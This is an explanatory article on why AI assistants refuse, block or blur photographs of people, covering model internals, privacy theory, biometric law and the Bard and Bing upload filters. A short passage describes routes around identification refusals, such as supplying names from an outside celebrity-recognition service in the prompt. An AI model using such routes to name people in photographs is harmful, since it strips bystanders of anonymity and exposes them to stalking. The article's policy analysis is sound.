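# Why AI assistants refuse or limit photographs of people

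## What an image assistant does with a photograph of a person

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Most of these assistants limit what they will do with a photograph of a person. Some have rejected such photographs, some have blurred the faces, and many describe the scene but will not identify the person. The companies' reasons for these limits mostly concern privacy, consent and the law. How the model processes a photograph determines what a given limit can prevent.

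A user uploads a photograph of a family in front of a monument, with strangers walking past behind them, and makes six requests.

| Request | Term | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "What is this monument?" | landmark recognition | The name of a thing |
| "Describe the scene." | description | An account of what is visible, without saying who anyone is |
| "Who is the woman?" | identification | Who a person in the image is |
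| "Is she the woman in this second photograph?" | face verification | Whether two images show the same person |
| "How old is she? What mood is she in?" | trait inference | A person's age, race, gender, health or emotion, stated from the image |
| "What job does she have?" | ungrounded inference | A conclusion about a person that the image and the text do not support |

Person detection means deciding whether an image contains a person, without deciding who it is. It is missing from the table because users seldom ask for it. A description such as "two adults and a child" depends on it, and so does any rule that applies only to pictures that contain people. A bystander is a person in a photograph who is not the user and has not agreed to its analysis. The strangers in the background are bystanders, and the woman may be one too.

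OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, lists refusals that cover the last four rows. They apply to questions of identity, which OpenAI took to include both "who is this?" and "are these the same person?", to sensitive traits such as age and race, and to ungrounded inferences. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in its testing programme, *Face Technology Evaluations*, where one track covers identity verification and another covers the processing and analysis of face images.

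The boundaries are less clear than they look in a table. A description can mention a smile because it is visible, but "she is happy" is a statement about emotion. OpenAI uses the question about her job as an example of an ungrounded one, since a picture of a person typically does not show the answer. But if the woman is wearing a firefighter's jacket and standing beside a fire engine, the image gives some support for an answer. Whether an inference is ungrounded therefore depends on the photograph as well as the question.

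The assistant answers all six requests in text. Separate rules cover generating or editing pictures of people. For example, Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people in February 2024, but the pause did not apply to reading photographs.

### From pixels to tokens

A vision-language model receives a photograph as a series of tokens, not as a list of people and things. Tokens are the units in which a language model takes its input; in text, a token is a word or a piece of one. To make image tokens, software cuts the photograph into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a token. The image tokens and the tokens of the user's question then go through the same network, which produces an answer one token at a time.

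Anthropic publishes the arithmetic for its Claude models. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, a patch is a block of 28×28 pixels, and an image costs

⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ tokens,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. An image of 1000×1000 pixels has 1000 / 28 ≈ 35.7 patches along each side, which rounds up to 36, so it costs 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens.

Recent Claude models also take at most 4,784 image tokens per picture, and Anthropic shrinks anything larger. This leaves much less detail in the faces of people in the background than in those of the people in front. If the family photograph measures 3840×2160 pixels, the model gets a version of 2576×1449. The face of a woman in the foreground that was 400 pixels wide still spans about ten patches, while a stranger's face that was 60 pixels wide is now 40 and touches two or three.

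This procedure handles the monument, the woman's coat and her face alike, as patches, and it has no separate face component that an engineer could remove. Anthropic notes that Claude analyses the images in a request jointly and keeps access to those from earlier turns, which makes the question about a second photograph possible. Claude does not receive the file's metadata, so even if the camera recorded its location, Claude has to identify the monument from the pixels and whatever the user has typed.

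### Why a model can name a famous face

A model can name a celebrity without being given a database of faces because it learns names from its training data. OpenAI first trained GPT-4V to predict the next word in documents, using text and images from the internet and from licensed sources. Photographs on the web often have captions that include names. When many pages show the same politician above the same name, producing that name after that face improves the model's predictions, so training strengthens the link between the two.

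OpenAI's researchers had already measured the effect in CLIP, an earlier model that scores how well a caption fits an image. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), they gave CLIP photographs of celebrities and a list of possible names. It chose correctly 59.2% of the time from 100 names and 43.3% from 1,000, compared with 1% and 0.1% for random guessing. Google's dedicated celebrity recogniser did better, but CLIP had no face dataset, only what the researchers called "names inferred from pre-training data".

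*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) used photographs of actors to test how many training pictures of a person a model needs to recognise them. The researchers showed CLIP models up to 30 pictures of one person along with 1,000 candidate names, and phrased the caption in 21 different ways. A person counted as recognised if, for at least one phrasing, the model chose the right name most often across the pictures. A model trained on 400 million captioned images recognised about three in five of the people who appeared in only 25 to 50 of them. With a smaller dataset of 2.8 million images, in which the researchers controlled how often each actor appeared, models recognised about two in three of the actors who appeared in ten pictures and about one in four of those who appeared in only one.

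Those figures overstate how well a model would identify someone for a chat user. The test pooled many photographs and included the right answer among the options, whereas a user typically sends one snapshot and provides no list of names. The experiment does show that a model can link a face to a name even when the person is not widely known.

Whether a model can name the woman at the monument depends largely on how many captioned pictures of her were in its training data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, which summarised reporting by the New York Times, GPT-4 could recognise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online. It was far less capable than Clearview AI or PimEyes, two services built to find people by their faces. If the woman is a private person, an unrestricted model may give no name or a wrong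 one. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, described a partial failure in which the model correctly identifies someone as a chief executive but gives the wrong name.

Researchers can see when a person's name appears inside a model. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens, which translates the network's intermediate state at each layer into the word it most resembles. They gave Gemma 3, an open model from Google, a picture of the Korean singer Jungkook. Up to about layer 30, the words were unrelated to the image. Around layer 34 the word was "Jungkook", and in the deepest layers it became "BTS", his band.

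The same team found that names help even when the task is only to compare faces. Each model had to pick, out of four faces, the one that matched a reference face. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open Chinese model, was right 84% of the time with celebrities it could recognise and 66% of the time with computer-generated strangers. The 2-billion version scored 77% and 41%, and random guessing would score 25%. To explain the gap, Shahgir and colleagues argue that a model that can name the person in both pictures can compare the names, which is easier than comparing the faces. They used small open models and only East Asian men's faces, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the large commercial assistants. A related model family, InternVL3.5, could not recognise most of the celebrities.

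An assistant names a monument in much the same way as it names a person. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits questions about pictured things into two steps, recognising the thing and then recalling facts about it. Across four recent models, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from a failure to recognise the thing, and 84.9% of those failures disappeared once the researchers supplied its name. Distinctive details helped the models recognise things. In one example, a model that describes a brick campus with a domed stadium names the wrong university, while a model that identifies the dome as the Carrier Dome correctly names Syracuse. A famous face can also be a distinctive detail. If an assistant names the monument but declines to name an equally famous woman standing in front of it, the difference comes from an added rule.

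### How a face recognition system differs

A face recognition system identifies people differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology*, a briefing for the US Congress, divides the process into three steps. The software first finds a face in the image. It then computes a face template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Finally, it compares that template with one or more templates of known faces.

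According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the system compares two templates and returns one number, the similarity score. The report describes two uses for this score. Face verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks a claimed identity against a single reference image, as a passport gate does. Identification is a one-to-many comparison that searches a whole gallery of stored templates for an unknown person.

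A face recognition system searches a gallery of enrolled faces, which are faces that a person or company has stored with names so that the system can recognise them later. If someone's face is in the gallery, a single good picture may be enough to find them, however obscure they are. If it is not, the system should return nothing. Britain's National Physical Laboratory states in a test report that no candidate should then score above the threshold for a match (NPL, 2025). A film star whom nobody has enrolled is therefore as unknown to the system as any other person missing from the gallery.

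Dedicated face recognition systems and vision-language models also receive different pictures. When Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues compared them in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026), the dedicated systems received faces that software had aligned and cropped to 112×112 pixels. The vision-language models received the uncropped images, because earlier work suggested that they benefit from the surroundings. In a photograph of someone at a monument, those surroundings include the person's clothes, their companions and the place, which are lost when the image is cropped to the face.

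Control over the data also differs. The operator of a gallery can delete the woman's template, after which the system cannot match her. In a vision-language model, the link between a face and a name is spread across the network's numerical weights, so there is no single entry to delete. A company that wants the model to stop naming people usually has to control its answers or its inputs.

The contrast is weaker for face verification, because a user can supply the reference picture. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked open models whether two images showed the same person and found that they performed well below dedicated systems. Less than a year later, Estrada-Real and colleagues found that Gemma 4 had a lower overall error rate than the dedicated systems in their test, although it missed many more true matches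 at the strictest setting. This explains why OpenAI grouped verification with identity. A user who uploads a labelled portrait of a colleague and asks whether she is the woman at the monument has in effect enrolled her for one conversation, even if she is not famous.

### Where a product can restrict

A company can intervene at four places: at upload, in the model's training, in written instructions, and in the tools the model may use.

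Software inspects the photograph at upload, before the model gets it. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard deleted uploaded pictures of people, and Microsoft's Bing Chat told users that it would blur them, The Decoder reported. Such a filter only needs to detect people. Its weakness is that it treats the six requests alike. Deleting the family photograph also prevents the assistant from naming the monument, while blurring the faces leaves the monument visible but makes a description of the woman less complete.

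Refusal training uses examples to train a model to decline a class of requests. One of OpenAI's examples pairs a photograph of a person with the question "What is this person's personality type?" and gives a one-line apology as the desired answer. Because the training applies to the combination of picture and question, the model can refuse that question and still describe the same photograph. The training changes what the model answers, but it does not necessarily erase the association between a face and a name.

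Companies give a model written instructions mainly through the system prompt, which they place before the user's conversation and can rewrite without retraining the model. Published usage policies are also written rules, but they are written for customers. Anthropic tells developers that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images", refers them to its usage policy, and adds that the model refuses such requests, so the same rule applies to both the customer and the model.

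Tools are programs that an assistant can call on, such as a web search, a reverse image search or a face recognition service. A company can leave out any tool that would supply a name, but developers who build on the model can add one back. *GETReason* (2025), a study of how well models extract the context of an image, found that OpenAI's models would not directly identify public figures but could use names supplied from elsewhere. The researchers ran the pictures through Amazon's celebrity recognition service, kept the matches with at least 99% confidence, and wrote those names into the prompt. Bing Chat pointed ordinary users to outside sources too, suggesting after it blurred a face that they look for the person through Google Images or social media.

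## The privacy, consent and legal reasons for the restrictions

In 2023 OpenAI cited privacy, privacy law and possible bias in the answers as its reasons for withholding the descriptions of faces that blind testers of GPT-4V wanted. Be My Eyes, whose app hosted the test, told its users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that OpenAI's software might blur faces "because of legitimate privacy considerations" and that both companies had to follow "an emerging patchwork of national and international laws". Be My Eyes was asking only for descriptions and set aside identification, which it said raised "very complicated legal issues".

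Neither company named a statute or set out an argument. More detailed explanations, such as that the companies want to protect strangers who never consented or that they fear lawsuits in Illinois, are reasonable inferences from what the products do and what the laws require. Protecting strangers is the main moral case for the rules.

### The argument from consent

The argument applies most clearly to the strangers who happened to walk past the monument while the user was taking the family photograph.

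1. The user has agreed to the assistant's terms. The bystanders have not.
2. People in public rely on most strangers not knowing who they are. An assistant that names them takes that anonymity away.
3. If someone uses the name to stalk, harass or wrongly accuse a person, the bystander suffers the harm, while the user gets the benefit of the answer.
4. A company should not expose people to such a risk for someone else's benefit unless they have agreed to it.

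It follows that an assistant should not name a person in a photograph just because the user asks.

The user's own agreement to the terms of service is weaker consent than it appears. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis notes in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) that consumers neither read nor understand these terms, partly because companies make them hard to read. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that clearer terms would not solve the problem, because people cannot understand all the relevant facts when they make a deal with a company that gathers data. This does little to weaken the argument, since a bystander has not agreed to the terms at all.

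A more serious difficulty is that if missing consent were enough to forbid an answer, the assistant would have to reject the whole photograph. It also processes bystanders' faces when it describes the scene or names the monument, and they have not agreed to that either. People often describe strangers to their friends without asking permission. The case for refusing only the question "who is she?" therefore depends on the loss of anonymity that naming her would cause and the harm that can follow.

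People disagree about whether anyone has a claim to anonymity in public. According to a reference article from Salem Press, supporters of face recognition say that people who show their faces should expect to give up some anonymity. Greenbaum (2017) described American courts as "at best split" on whether there is a right to anonymity that would protect people from tracking. The National Academies point out that face recognition can affect the values behind privacy without breaking any current law. In the United States, then, the claim that bystanders are entitled to anonymity is largely a moral one, and a company could accept it even where no court would enforce it.

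Identifying someone from a photograph can lead to severe harm because a name gives access to other records. The man who murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer had traced her through drivers' records, and public anger over the killing helped bring about a 1994 US law restricting the sale of those records. He already knew who she was, so the case is evidence of the danger of linking a name to an address, not of recognising faces. But if a stalker has only a photograph, identifying the person in it would provide the name needed to search such records.

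A wrong name can hurt someone who is not in the photograph. If a user uploads a picture of a shoplifter and the model names a person who looks similar, that person faces the accusation even though they never agreed to the service's terms.

### Why a face in public can still carry a privacy claim

Many older theories of privacy covered only intimate or secret facts, so they could not support a privacy claim by someone in plain view. Nissenbaum developed a theory that can. In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998), she observed that people happily tell a doctor about their bodies and a loan officer about their money, yet resent a shop clerk who wants a name and address for a cash purchase. People can even become indignant when a stranger in a public square asks their name. Although a name is not a secret, they object because the situation does not call for it.

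Nissenbaum called respect for such expectations contextual integrity. Every setting has norms about what information fits it and where that information may go, and breaking those norms violates contextual integrity, whether or not the information is sensitive. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that surveillance in public violates a right to privacy because it breaks such norms. OpenAI's system card cites her later book, *Privacy in Context*, among five works on privacy, fairness and the role of AI in society, but does not apply the theory.

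Later versions of the theory describe any flow of information by five parameters, which Diamantis lists. These parameters show how naming the woman at the monument differs from seeing her there.

| Parameter | A passer-by sees her | An assistant names her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | The woman, by being there | The company that runs the assistant |
| Recipient | The people around her | Whoever has the photograph |
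| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | Her appearance | Her name, and whatever a search for it turns up |
| Transmission principle (the norm that governs the transfer) | People may look at one another in a public place | The user gets the name without her knowledge |

The theory prescribes two steps for judging a new technology. An analyst first finds an older setting that resembles the new one and checks whether the new flow of information follows its norms. If it does not, the analyst considers whether the flow still serves the purposes of the setting, or broader moral and political values, well enough to be acceptable. The assistant could be compared to the stranger in the public square, and that comparison counts against naming the woman. The user might say that using the assistant is more like asking a friend at a party who just came in, which nobody minds. But the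 friend knows only a few hundred people and can see who is asking and why.

Critics have attacked the theory because its result depends largely on which comparison is chosen. Diamantis cites several who argue that it gives no determinate answers, and he worries that companies with large legal budgets would usually win the argument in court over which comparison fits. His worry is about the theory as a legal rule, and the theory remains persuasive as an explanation of why people mind when a stranger learns their name.

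Nissenbaum raised another objection. If the norms were only habits, people would get used to cameras that name everyone, and the complaints would stop. She replied that at least some of the norms protect something of independent value, and gave an example from the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman. A woman can march for gay rights in San Francisco and keep her sexuality from her family and co-workers in Sacramento. Thousands of people may see her at the march, but very few can connect her to her other life. A co-worker with a photograph of the crowd and an assistant that names faces could make that connection in seconds.

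### Public figures, the dead and other hard cases

The argument from consent is considerably weaker for famous people. A prime minister giving a speech cannot expect to be anonymous, and naming the prime minister puts nobody in new danger. The public also has an interest in knowing what its politicians do. In 2023, OpenAI listed among its unresolved issues whether models should identify "public figures such as Alan Turing from their images".

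The case for refusing anyway is mostly practical. To make an exception for public figures, an assistant has to identify everyone and then decide who counts as famous. Fame also comes in degrees. OpenAI's own tests sorted people into celebrities, public servants and politicians, "semi-private" individuals and private ones, and used photographs of employees for the last two groups. Someone whose embarrassing video spread last week doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. An assistant might also mistake a private person for an actor they resemble.

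Even a real celebrity has a private life, as Schaeffer's murder shows. Naming an actress in a still from a film doesn't reveal where she is, but naming her in a snapshot taken outside a block of flats might. An exception for public figures would work better if it took account of the scene as well as the person, but this would require much finer judgement than a rule against naming anyone. A company may reasonably prefer the simple rule because the line is hard to draw, but lack of consent is a poor reason to refuse to name the prime minister.

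Dead people, such as Turing, who died in 1954, can neither consent nor suffer from stalking. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not cover them, although member states may add their own rules. A historian who wants to name the faces in a photograph from 1910 threatens almost nobody, but naming the victim in a photograph of last night's car crash could hurt the victim's family, who may not have heard yet. An assistant often cannot tell from the picture which situation applies.

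Naming a woman in a photograph can reveal private information even if the photograph is already on the web. An assistant adds nothing by repeating a name from the caption, but many published pictures have no such caption. Nissenbaum warned against treating information as "up for grabs" once it has left its original setting. Her second concern was aggregation, which means combining scattered facts into a fuller profile of a person. This applies directly to models that learn names from captions. If a model can name the woman, somebody has probably already published her face and name together, but the answer also links her name to this photograph, which may show where she was, when, and with whom.

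In principle, the privacy and consent objections don't apply to photographs of the user, who has agreed, loses no anonymity and bears any harm that follows. But an assistant can't easily confirm that a photograph shows the user. A stalker can upload a picture of a stranger and write "this is me", and the obvious way to check would be to compare the picture with a live image of the user. That is face verification, which OpenAI refused along with identification. Users lose little when an assistant refuses to identify them, since they know their own names, but blind users lose much more when it refuses to describe them.

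A determined stalker can use a face search engine such as PimEyes, so a chat assistant's refusal probably does little to stop that person. It may still stop a casual user who would ask in an app that is already open but would not look for a specialist service. Nissenbaum described a similar effect in public records. When people had to travel to a courthouse and copy records by hand, the effort protected privacy, and computers removed that protection without changing what was officially public. How many casual users a refusal deters is an empirical question, and the argument from consent is weaker if it deters very few.

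### Illinois and Texas

Illinois law can require the consent of the person in the picture. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) restricts what private companies and individuals may do with "biometric identifiers", which it defines as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "scan of hand or face geometry". The legislators reasoned that people can replace a stolen social security number but not their biometric features.

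The definition excludes photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair colour and eye colour, so an assistant's description of "a tall woman with brown hair" falls outside it. A second category, "biometric information", covers any information based on a biometric identifier and used to identify someone, but not information derived from the excluded items.

Before a company may "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" a person's biometric identifier, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the identifier, for what purpose and for how long. It must also get a written release from the person or their legally authorised representative. The user of a chat assistant usually cannot sign for anyone else in the picture, although a parent may be able to sign for a child. The company has no way to reach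 the strangers in the background, so if its software scans their face geometry, it cannot realistically comply.

People can sue a company that violates their rights for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, or for their actual loss if that is greater, plus legal fees. They do not have to prove a financial loss to seek the fixed sums. A company that negligently scanned the faces of 100,000 people could owe $100 million in damages, or $500 million if it acted recklessly.

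Repeated scans used to greatly increase what a company could owe. According to Recording Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Laws* (2026), the restaurant chain White Castle faced possible liability of up to $17 billion because its employees had scanned their fingerprints several times per shift for years. The Illinois General Assembly responded with *Public Act 103-0769*, which took effect in August 2024. Now a company that collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method, however often, commits one violation and owes at most one recovery. A bystander who appears in 50 users' photographs might therefore have only one claim, though 50 different bystanders would still have one each. The amendment also allows people to sign a release electronically.

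Texas has a similar law, the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act. It requires a company to inform people and obtain their consent before capturing records of their face geometry for a commercial purpose, but the consent need not be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle a case about face recognition in Facebook photographs.

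### The European Union

Article 9 of the GDPR, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, bans the processing of certain data unless an exception applies. The ban covers data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, as well as data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. It also covers "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". One exception is explicit consent from the person the data concern. Another applies when that person has manifestly made the data public. This might cover a portrait that a woman posts under her own name, but it is harder to apply when someone else posts a picture of her.

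A photograph of a face falls under the biometric part of Article 9 only when someone processes it "through a specific technical means allowing the unique identification or authentication" of a person. VeraSafe's *Recital 51 Protecting sensitive personal data* reproduces this test, which comes from Recital 51, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles. Running the family photograph through a face recognition system meets the test, but storing it does not. A photograph that is not biometric data can still be ordinary personal data, for which the company needs a lawful basis.

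The EU's AI Act also bans particular uses of AI. Article 5 prohibits systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or security cameras (*Article 5 prohibited AI practices*, a copy of the text). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that this ban applies when someone builds the database, before any recognition takes place. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives as a typical case a tool that indiscriminately collects faces from social media to make a database of several billion images. That describes a face search engine better than a chat assistant. Web photographs used to train an assistant may also include billions of faces, but the developer does not normally arrange them in a searchable gallery.

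*EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a guide to the Act, summarises two other bans that concern trait inference. One covers emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety purposes. A manager who uploads a photograph of a meeting and asks an assistant which people look resentful could fall under it, but a user who asks about a friend's mood at the monument would not. The other covers systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, their political views, whether they belong to a trade union, their religion or philosophical convictions, or their sex life or sexual orientation. Age and gender are not on that list. A guess about religion based on a headscarf may also escape the ban, since a headscarf is not a feature of the body.

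None of these bans directly prevents an assistant from telling a private user who is in a photograph. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change that, but it added bans on AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that these additions apply from 2 December 2026. They cover making images rather than interpreting them, but they settle a similar question about consent by requiring the explicit consent of the person depicted in an intimate image, whatever the user has agreed to. The regulation also mentions refusal training among the safeguards a company could use.

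### Does naming a face without a template count as biometric processing?

These laws either predate chat assistants that read photographs or address other systems, so they don't fit vision-language models well. For example, an unrestricted assistant might name one of the strangers at the monument, a well-known singer, even though the company has no gallery of enrolled faces and has never computed a face template of her. It is unclear whether the company would then have processed biometric data.

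PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, derives four conditions from the GDPR's definition of biometric data. The data must be personal data, result from "specific technical processing", relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. PANELFIT's example of technical processing is extracting facial features from a picture to measure them.

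A company could argue that its model does no biometric processing, since it handles the singer's face as it handles the monument and produces no separate set of facial measurements. The Irish government took a narrow view of the definition when it told parliament that collecting a simple JPEG portrait and printing it on a public services card was not biometric processing (Oireachtas, 2018). That answer gives the company only limited support, because printing a portrait does not identify the person in it.

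The opposite argument is that if a model receives a photograph and produces the name of one particular person, something in the processing must have allowed her unique identification. Shahgir and colleagues found that a singer's name emerged in a model's deeper layers before the model answered. The definition does not require storage, so the processing could still involve biometric data even if the company keeps no template. The Irish law firm McGarr Solicitors goes further and contends that any image of a face that allows identification is biometric data. This reading relies on the definition's example of "facial images", but it is hard to reconcile with recital 51, under which photographs do not automatically qualify.

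The company's better argument therefore concerns the word "specific", which could be read for or against it. If the word means a technique made for recognising people, a general image model may fall outside the definition. If it means any definite technical operation that yields an identity, the definition covers the model whenever it can name the person. The status of the data would then depend on who is in the picture, since the model can name the singer but not the unknown man beside her. The case for including the model is clearer for face verification, because recital 51 mentions authentication and the user supplies a reference face for the comparison.

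Article 9 of the GDPR covers biometric data when someone processes them to identify a person uniquely. This gives a company a legal reason to refuse "Who is she?" while answering "Describe the scene", because only the first question seeks to identify someone, even though the model receives the same image tokens for both. The AI Act complicates this distinction for trait inference. Recital 14 ties the Act's notion of biometric data to the GDPR's definition, which requires that the data allow identification, but adds that biometric data can also be used to categorise people and recognise their emotions.

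Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers scans of face geometry but excludes photographs and information derived from them, so a company can argue that data taken from a photograph is exempt. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Chicago refused to dismiss a claim about face templates that Google had made from photographs, and held that the Act could cover a scan of face geometry even if it came from a picture. The ruling does not settle whether a vision-language model makes such a scan. The model isn't designed to measure the distance between the eyes, but if it can recognise a person from their face, its internal numbers must capture something about that face.

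Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account, sued Meta because Facebook had computed "face signatures" from photographs his friends uploaded. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected a lower court's view that the Act did not protect people who had no relationship with the company. Zellmer still lost, because the court held that the Act covers only data that can identify someone, and the face signatures of people without accounts could not. By the same reasoning, a claim by the unknown man at the monument would probably fail, while the singer's would be stronger. Refusal training might help a company less under the Act than under Article 9, since the court looked at whether the data could identify someone, and a model trained not to name the singer may still be able to recognise her.

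## Blocking or blurring photographs before the model sees them

If a model can recognise the singer at the monument, the company can stop the model from seeing her face instead of controlling what it says about her. A detector, a small separate program that looks for people or faces, checks uploaded photographs before they reach the model.

### How the filter decides

The filter works in three steps.

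1. The detector gives regions of the photograph a score between 0 and 1. It has learned from pictures in which people marked every face or body, and a region scores high if it closely resembles those examples.
2. The software compares each score with a threshold that the company has chosen.
3. If any score reaches the threshold, the product rejects the whole image or blurs the regions that scored high enough. If none does, the photograph goes to the model unchanged.

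A higher threshold reduces false detections but misses more real people. Suppose the detector gives these invented scores: 0.99 for the woman's face, 0.55 for a bronze general on the monument, and 0.40 for a stranger half turned away in the background. With a threshold of 0.5, the software treats the statue as a person and misses the stranger. A threshold of 0.6 would exclude the statue and one of 0.3 would include the stranger, but no threshold can do both because the statue scores higher than the stranger.

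The company must also choose between detecting faces and detecting people. A face detector misses someone with their back to the camera, which matters little if the aim is to prevent recognition by face. A person detector finds that person too, so using it means rejecting more holiday photographs.

Blurring needs a better detector than blocking does. Suppose a detector has a 95% chance of finding each face, and a photograph contains five faces. A product that blocks such photographs needs to find only one face, so it fails only if it misses all five, which has a probability of 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. A product that blurs has to find every face, which has a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly a quarter of these photographs would therefore reach the model with at least one face visible. This calculation assumes that the detector's misses are independent. In practice, poor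 light or low resolution affects all the faces in a picture, which makes blocking less reliable than the calculation suggests and blurring more reliable. The faces that a detector misses also tend to be small and in the background, so they give the model little detail.

### What a block costs

All the numbers in this example are invented. Users upload 1,000 images, 300 of which contain a person. The user asks about identity in 30 of those 300 cases. The detector catches 98% of the images with people and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, and the product rejects every flagged image.

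| Upload | Number | Blocked | Let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person in the image, question about identity | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| Person in the image, other question | 270 | 265 | 5 |
| No person in the image | 700 | 14 | 686 |
| Total | 1,000 | 308 | 692 |

The product blocks 308 images, and in 279 of those cases, about nine in ten, the user had not asked who anyone was. A better detector would hardly change this, because the rule is to block any image with a person in it, whatever the user asks. Even a perfect detector would block all 300 images with people, including 270 where the request had nothing to do with identity.

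The share of identity questions matters much more than the detector's accuracy, but little public evidence exists about that share. OpenAI sampled prompts that early users sent to GPT-4V in July and August 2023, but it grouped "who is this?" with "what" and "where" questions in a category that made up 20% of the sample.

In the example, the company blocks between nine and ten other requests for every identity question it stops. This is worthwhile only if answering an identity question does more than nine times as much harm as a needless block. The case for blocking is weaker if the model can name few of the people in users' photographs. If it could name only one in ten, the filter would stop it from naming about three people while also blocking 279 other requests. But some of those 279 users may have asked about a person's age or mood, which the company might also want to refuse.

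A company might still choose to block photographs at launch, because it does not yet know how its model will behave with millions of users. Refusal training works only if the model recognises a forbidden question however the user words it. A filter at upload checks only the photograph, so rewording the question cannot get around it. The filter also covers identification, face verification and trait inference with one rule, and the company can switch it off later without retraining the model. Rejecting a user's holiday picture is also less harmful to the company than giving a stalker a stranger's name, since the first annoys a user and the second could bring a lawsuit and weeks of bad press.

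### Bard and the deleted photographs

Google began letting users upload images to Bard on 13 July 2023. Its announcement, *Bard's latest update*, described the feature as bringing the capabilities of Google Lens, the company's visual search tool, into the chatbot. A user who uploaded a picture of a person got the reply "Sorry, I can't help with images of people yet."

That wording comes from tests in *How Good is Google Bard's Visual Understanding?* (Qin, Ji and colleagues, 2023), which also found that Bard deleted any picture containing a face or a person. One test asked Bard whether the sentiment in each of four photographs was positive or negative. Bard rejected three. The filter missed the fourth, which showed a group of people beside a flooded beach, and no other safeguard stopped Bard from replying that the people seemed worried about the water.

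A second picture also seems to have got past the filter. When the researchers asked "Does anyone appear in the image?", Bard wrongly answered that no one did, so the model apparently missed the same person as the filter. Bard also removed a rainy traffic scene with the message "I can't process this file." This might have been a false alarm by the person detector, but the message didn't include a reason. Qin and colleagues picked a few examples by hand and had no automated access to Bard, so their tests show what kinds of mistakes the filter made but not how often.

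The block prevented people from asking ordinary questions about pictures with people in them, even questions that didn't require identifying anyone, such as how many workers are on a scaffold. For *Google Bard Accepts Images in Prompts*, a test published on 21 July 2023, the computer vision company Roboflow asked Bard to count the people in photographs of workers in hard hats. Bard rejected the pictures. It tried to refuse any image with a person in it, even if that person was not the main subject, and Roboflow concluded that this significantly narrowed the range of pictures people could use.

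Google was less cautious with photographs of people in Google Lens than in Bard. The Decoder found that Lens correctly identified a photograph of Sam Altman while Bard was deleting such pictures. Google had built Bard's image feature on Lens, so it had the technology to identify people and chose to block the pictures in the chatbot.

Bard still rejected portraits in October 2023. The exact date Google dropped the block is unclear, but Gemini, which replaced Bard, now accepts photographs of people.

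### Bing and the privacy blur

Microsoft announced image uploads for Bing Chat in the same month as Google. In *Bing Chat Enterprise announced, multimodal Visual Search rolling out to Bing Chat*, the company invited users to upload or take a picture and ask Bing about it. Some users had received the feature weeks earlier. Some of them saw the message "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat", according to *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a New York Times report reprinted by Deccan Herald. A Microsoft spokesperson declined to share technical details.

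Microsoft later described the method in a guide to Copilot in Bing, the chatbot's name since November 2023. The software used context clues to decide where to blur and tried to blur every face before it sent an image to the model. The model could then compare the blurred picture with public images on the web. Microsoft acknowledged that this could still identify a famous basketball player from the jersey's number and colour and the hoop in the background. It also warned that the chatbot might describe someone as having a blurred face, because the model received the image already blurred.

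The guide dates from February 2024, so the blur lasted at least until then. It is unclear when Microsoft removed it.

Blurring keeps much of the information that blocking removes. When the faces in the family photograph are blurred, the results vary from request to request.

| Request | What a model can still do with blurred faces |
| --- | --- |
| "What is this monument?" | Answer in full |
| "Describe the scene." | Describe clothes, positions and setting, but not expressions |
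| "Who is the woman?" | Name her only if something other than her face gives her away |
| "Is she the woman in this second photograph?" | Guess from hair, build and clothes |
| "How old is she? What mood is she in?" | Guess from posture, hair and clothes |
| "What job does she have?" | Guess about as well as before, since a face rarely shows a job |

Blurring is therefore a fairly precise way to stop recognition by face, but a poor way to stop ungrounded inferences. A model can still guess the woman's job from her coat. If asked about her mood, it may even guess more than it should, because it can no longer see her face, which is the best evidence.

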